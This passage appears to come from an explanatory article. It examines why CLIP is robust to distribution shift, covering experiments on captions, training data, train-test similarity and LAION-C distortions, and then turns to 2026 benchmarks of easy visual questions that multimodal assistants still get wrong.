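p(class k) = exp(τ · cos(I, Tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · cos(I, Tⱼ)),

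where I is the list for the image and Tₖ is the list for the sentence about class k. Suppose the photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to the bus sentence, 0.25 to the car sentence and 0.22 to the motorbike sentence, and τ is 100. The logits are then 30, 25 and 22, and the confidence in "bus" is 0.993.

This procedure, called zero-shot classification, needs no labelled examples of buses. A user who expects tapirs can add "a photo of a tapir" to the list. If nobody adds it, CLIP still divides all its probability among the listed classes, as any softmax classifier does.

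### Why CLIP did not fit the line

Networks trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection process. CLIP loses about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). The difference is much larger on other test sets. Taesiri and colleagues found that a CLIP model and a ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 30 points higher on ObjectNet and 52 points higher on ImageNet-R. OpenAI reports in its CLIP announcement that the system closes up to 75% of the "robustness gap" between ordinary and shifted images.

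CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift was well above the trend line for ImageNet networks. Special training methods had not come close to this gain in effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

However, the comparison slightly favours CLIP. ImageNet is an IID test for a network trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which had less chance to learn the labellers' habits. CLIP may lie above the line partly because its ImageNet score understates its general skill. This explanation fits a finding, cited by Fang and colleagues, that effective robustness fell almost steadily as researchers fine-tuned models. But CLIP's higher accuracy on ObjectNet is a real gain regardless of the line's position.

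### Data, captions or training objective?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues looked for evidence on five possible causes of its robustness.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier experiments with random subsets of a training set | None, although accuracy changed |
| Captions during training | Captions or class labels for the same ImageNet pictures | None |
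| Wording of the class sentences | More than a hundred combinations of wordings and class names | None beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
| Contrastive loss | Three other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Kind of training images | Flickr pictures instead of ImageNet | Clear gain |

To test the captions, the team needed pictures with both captions and class labels. They started from the web addresses of ImageNet's 14 million pictures, kept those from Flickr that belonged to the 1,000 competition classes, and retrieved their titles, descriptions and tags. After removing pictures that were not in the competition's training set, they had 463,622 captioned pictures. The text contained the class name for 94% of these.

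They then trained one ResNet-50 with the captions, as in CLIP, and another with the class labels. The network trained with labels was more accurate on ImageNet, at 48.7% compared with 31.5%, but both had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network, which had learned from the original 400 million pairs, improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

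For the opposite test, the team removed most of the language from a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. CLIP training on this set was known to give extra robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures alone. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave labels for 1.7 million pictures, and trained an ordinary classifier on those.

| Training on the Flickr pictures | ImageNet | Average on shifted test sets |
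|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then class names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two networks had similar effective robustness, so the full captions contributed little to it. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help only indirectly, because they let developers train on varied pictures without paying people to label them.

This is strong evidence against the idea that language itself makes a classifier robust, at least in networks of this size. The networks in these experiments classified at most about half of ImageNet pictures correctly, so the results may not hold for a network as accurate as OpenAI's. The conclusion is also broad, because "the training distribution" covers everything about the pictures, including their variety, quality and resemblance to the test images. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on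 a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

### Has CLIP already seen the test images?

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was about 2%, and it rarely changed accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Exact copies therefore explain very little of CLIP's accuracy, but its results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, suggest that it benefits from training images that resemble the test images. CLIP labelled only 88% of the digits correctly, worse than a very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels, and its training data contained almost nothing that looked like the digits.

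Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested how CLIP's accuracy depends on the similarity between test pictures and those in LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web pictures. They measured similarity by comparing the lists of numbers that a CLIP model computes for each picture. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet classes, CLIP correctly labelled 35% of the drawings that had nothing similar in LAION and up to 69% of those that had a near copy there.

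That correlation doesn't prove that the similar pictures caused the correct answers, because common objects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. The team therefore removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again:

1. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and noted its similarity.
2. They deleted every web picture that was more similar to the test image than that. If the closest ImageNet picture to a drawing of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they deleted every web picture above 0.6.
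3. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what remained.

After this, the web collection was no closer to any test image than ImageNet was. The team had already removed many near-duplicates to save computation, which left a starting collection of 201 million images, including ImageNet's. The table shows the effect of preparing a separate training set for each test.

| Test set | Pictures deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
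|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |

Deleting the pictures for all the test sets at once, 12.4 million in total, lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 44.1% on the sketches and 67.9% on ImageNet-R.

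A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to label about 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP's advantage was therefore about 36 points before the deletion and 31 points after it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close resemblance between training and test images explains only a small part of CLIP's performance.

For ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the web collection had few pictures closer to the test images than ImageNet's were, and deleting them barely changed accuracy. This is useful evidence about photographs of odd poses and settings, but the network was small and still got more than three quarters of ImageNet-A wrong. The CLIP model that scored 71% on ImageNet-A in Taesiri and colleagues' experiments was much larger, so the deletion experiment doesn't show how much the resemblance between training and test images contributed to that score.

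### Removing a whole style

The deletion removed drawings of dogs that closely matched a test drawing, but it left many other drawings in the training set, including drawings of cats and less similar drawings of dogs. CLIP could therefore still learn what drawings look like in general.

In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted LAION pictures into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They trained CLIP models on only one kind and tested them on the other. The models' robustness fell to about that of networks trained on ImageNet. They conclude that generalising to an unfamiliar kind of picture remains an unsolved problem, even with very large training sets.

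The two results are consistent if CLIP can combine what it has learned from different pictures. A network trained on photographs of dogs and drawings of cats may recognise a drawing of a dog, but it would have nothing to combine if it had never trained on a drawing. If this explanation is right, web-scale training helps mainly by exposing the network to more styles, rather than by teaching it to handle styles missing from its training data. The explanation is an inference from the two experiments. A direct test would remove all drawings of some objects from the training data while keeping drawings of others.

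The same may be true of poses or weather, but it is harder to test, because removing every "unusual situation" from a web collection requires first deciding what counts as one. People can separate drawings from photographs fairly reliably, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out awkward cases, such as tattoos and small sketches on objects in photographs. They found no clear way to define the kind of picture that makes up ImageNet-A.

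### Distortions that the web does not contain

Another approach is to keep the training data and design test images that it is very unlikely to contain. *LAION-C* reports that pictures like those in ImageNet-C are easy to find by searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions, so it introduces a test set designed to differ more from web pictures. The Fréchet Inception Distance between this test set and LAION is about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

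The new test set has six kinds of distortion, each at five strengths:

- *Mosaic* replaces small tiles of the photograph with other pictures of a similar average colour.
- *Glitched* shifts parts of the photograph sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the photograph as short, slightly bent strokes.
- *Geometric shapes* covers it with between 150 and 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
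- *Stickers* scatters between 100 and 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it.
- *Luminance checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

The team applied these to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair, producing more than 130,000 pictures. They tested 58 vision models, two multimodal assistants and 19 students. Each student viewed 600 pictures for 2.5 seconds each, with two seconds after each picture to click on one of 16 icons. Students received small bonuses for high accuracy.

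The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G and EVA-02 are large vision transformers, and GPT-4o is an OpenAI assistant from 2024.

| Observer | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
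| EVA-02 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| People, average | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| People, best | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |

EVA-02 beat the average person on all six distortions. ResNet-50 did far worse than people on every one, although the two networks are only nine points apart on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The best modern networks have therefore become much better at handling distortions they are unlikely to have trained on, and familiarity with the test images does not easily explain that improvement.

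Small differences between the best people and the best networks are not meaningful. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so about six people judged each one. Each person's score has a standard error of nearly three points, and EVA-02's lead over the best person on vertical lines is no larger than that error. The leads of more than 30 points on the checkerboard and geometric shapes are far too large to be chance. The overall average depends on which six distortions the team chose, and three more like the mosaic would have brought people much closer to the networks.

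The large leads may also come from background cues rather than better recognition of the object. Geometric shapes cover 62% to 93% of the object, depending on the strength, and stickers cover 66% to 92%. The team suspects that networks use the bits of background that remain visible. Guessing "boat" from a few blue pixels works well on this test but would work poorly for a boat on a city street.

The team's other explanation is that networks such as EVA learned to cope with hidden parts during pre-training, when they had to fill in masked patches of an image. The sticker scores partly support this. BEiT-v2-L, another network trained on masked patches, scored 43.8%, about twice as much as most of the large networks pre-trained with captions. But it scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes, so practice with square patches may not help with other kinds of cover. If this explanation is right, the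 sticker test is somewhat like the networks' training, even though the web contains few such pictures.

### Different mistakes from people's

*LAION-C* also compares *which* pictures people and networks get wrong, using a measure called error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If a person and a network each label 70% of pictures correctly, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.17 / 0.42, or about 0.40.

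The κ between the networks and people was no higher than about 0.45, where 1 would mean identical errors. A network that is more accurate than people on average can therefore still fail on edge cases that people find easy.

The team also fine-tuned a large CLIP-based transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the six distortions, which raised its average accuracy from 57% to 88% and its accuracy on vertical lines from 51% to 94%. The distorted pictures evidently still contained enough information to classify them, but the network could not use much of it before fine-tuning. The team warns that the fine-tuned network may have learned cues that people would not use. Even so, the size of the gain suggests that web-scale training has reduced the problem of unfamiliar images without removing it.

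### Easy questions for multimodal assistants

Most recent tests of the strongest models involve more than naming an object. Multimodal assistants such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 respond in words to a picture and a question. Their developers don't publish the full training data, so outsiders can't tell which pictures are out of distribution. Researchers can instead look for questions that people find easy and assistants get wrong.

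*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, 316 of them with an image. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Others ask for colours, the direction of an arrow or the text on a sign. The questions without images test skills such as simple logic and sorting. The full set is divided into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that need the same skill.

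Each model answered every question six times. A family's consistency score is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are correct for all four questions, so 16 answers have to be right. If a model answers three questions correctly every time and the fourth in five of six tries, only 5 of the 15 possible draws for the fourth question contain four correct answers, so a single mistake in 24 answers lowers the family's score from 100% to 33%.

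| Model | Single try | Consistency, all families | Consistency, vision families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on consistency. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly every time. Nearly all of its errors therefore come not from occasional lapses but from about 2% of the questions, which it gets wrong on all four tries even though it can answer their close variants. Across all 18 models, such repeated failures account for roughly half of the lost consistency.

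Different models often fail on the same variant. In one family of four variants about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models got the same one wrong, while the other three caused very few mistakes. The variants were meant to be equally difficult, so some detail of the picture or wording affects the models much more than the question writers expected.

### How the questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that a model had already answered wrongly, so these scores don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use. For each original question, at least one of five models had to give a wrong answer at least once in four tries, and for each variant, at least one of seven models had to fail. This filter resembles the one behind ImageNet-A but is much milder, since one error by one model was enough, and 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the collection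 was complete.

People also make mistakes on these "easy" questions. Four people answered each original question, and the team discarded any that more than one person got wrong. On the remaining questions, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. The reviewers attributed these errors to carelessness, not to unclear questions. The team did not test people on the variants. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each of four questions correctly and made errors independently, they would get all four right only 68% of the time. The test therefore doesn't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

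People and models found different kinds of questions difficult. On the original 315 questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and procedures (76%). On the final selection of questions, models did worst on vision (83%) and best on mathematics (98%).

### What the assistants fail to see

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, but 58% of the questions contain an image, so visual errors would be common even if images were no harder than text. The 73% figure also relies on another AI model's judgement of each error, although using a second model as the judge gave 72%.

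Extra reasoning helps less with visual errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency on mathematics and procedures from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision only from 66.8% to 69.9%. More reasoning can correct a slip in a calculation, but it helps little if the model has misread the picture.

Few of the errors resemble those of the ECCV challenge. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting for 23%. All other visual errors, including wrongly named objects, accounted for at most 19%. The closest link to the older tests is occlusion. In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved something partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring. Most of the images came from an image generator, so the results may differ on real photographs.

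Other tests from 2026 point to similar weaknesses, but their scores vary enormously:

- *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions on 21 visual abilities. Before the addition of GPT-6 Astra, none of eight models had solved 62% of the counting questions or 25% of those on recognising contours in any of three runs. GPT-6 Astra then came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities, but the best score of any model on reading text was still only 45.3%.
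- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed answers from 24 models by cause. Visual perception accounts for 53%, and confusing an object, a person or someone's role accounts for 20%. When at least five models failed the same task, a median of 80% failed for the same reason.
- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks that require looking over a picture step by step, such as counting separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, and GPT-5.5, the best of six models, managed 10.6%. This was in July, before the GPT-6 models, and each task had only five questions.

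The gap between 10.6% and 97.8% comes more from the choice of questions than from progress between July and November. Each team looked for tasks that are hard for models, and some put much more effort into the search than others. The tests are good evidence that strong assistants still have specific visual weaknesses, but they don't measure how often those weaknesses matter in everyday pictures.

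They also do not show whether an assistant would recognise the overturned bus. A researcher could test this by giving current assistants the OOD-CV photographs and the ten class names, then counting the errors. But most of the unusual photographs came from the web, so the assistants may well have trained on them.
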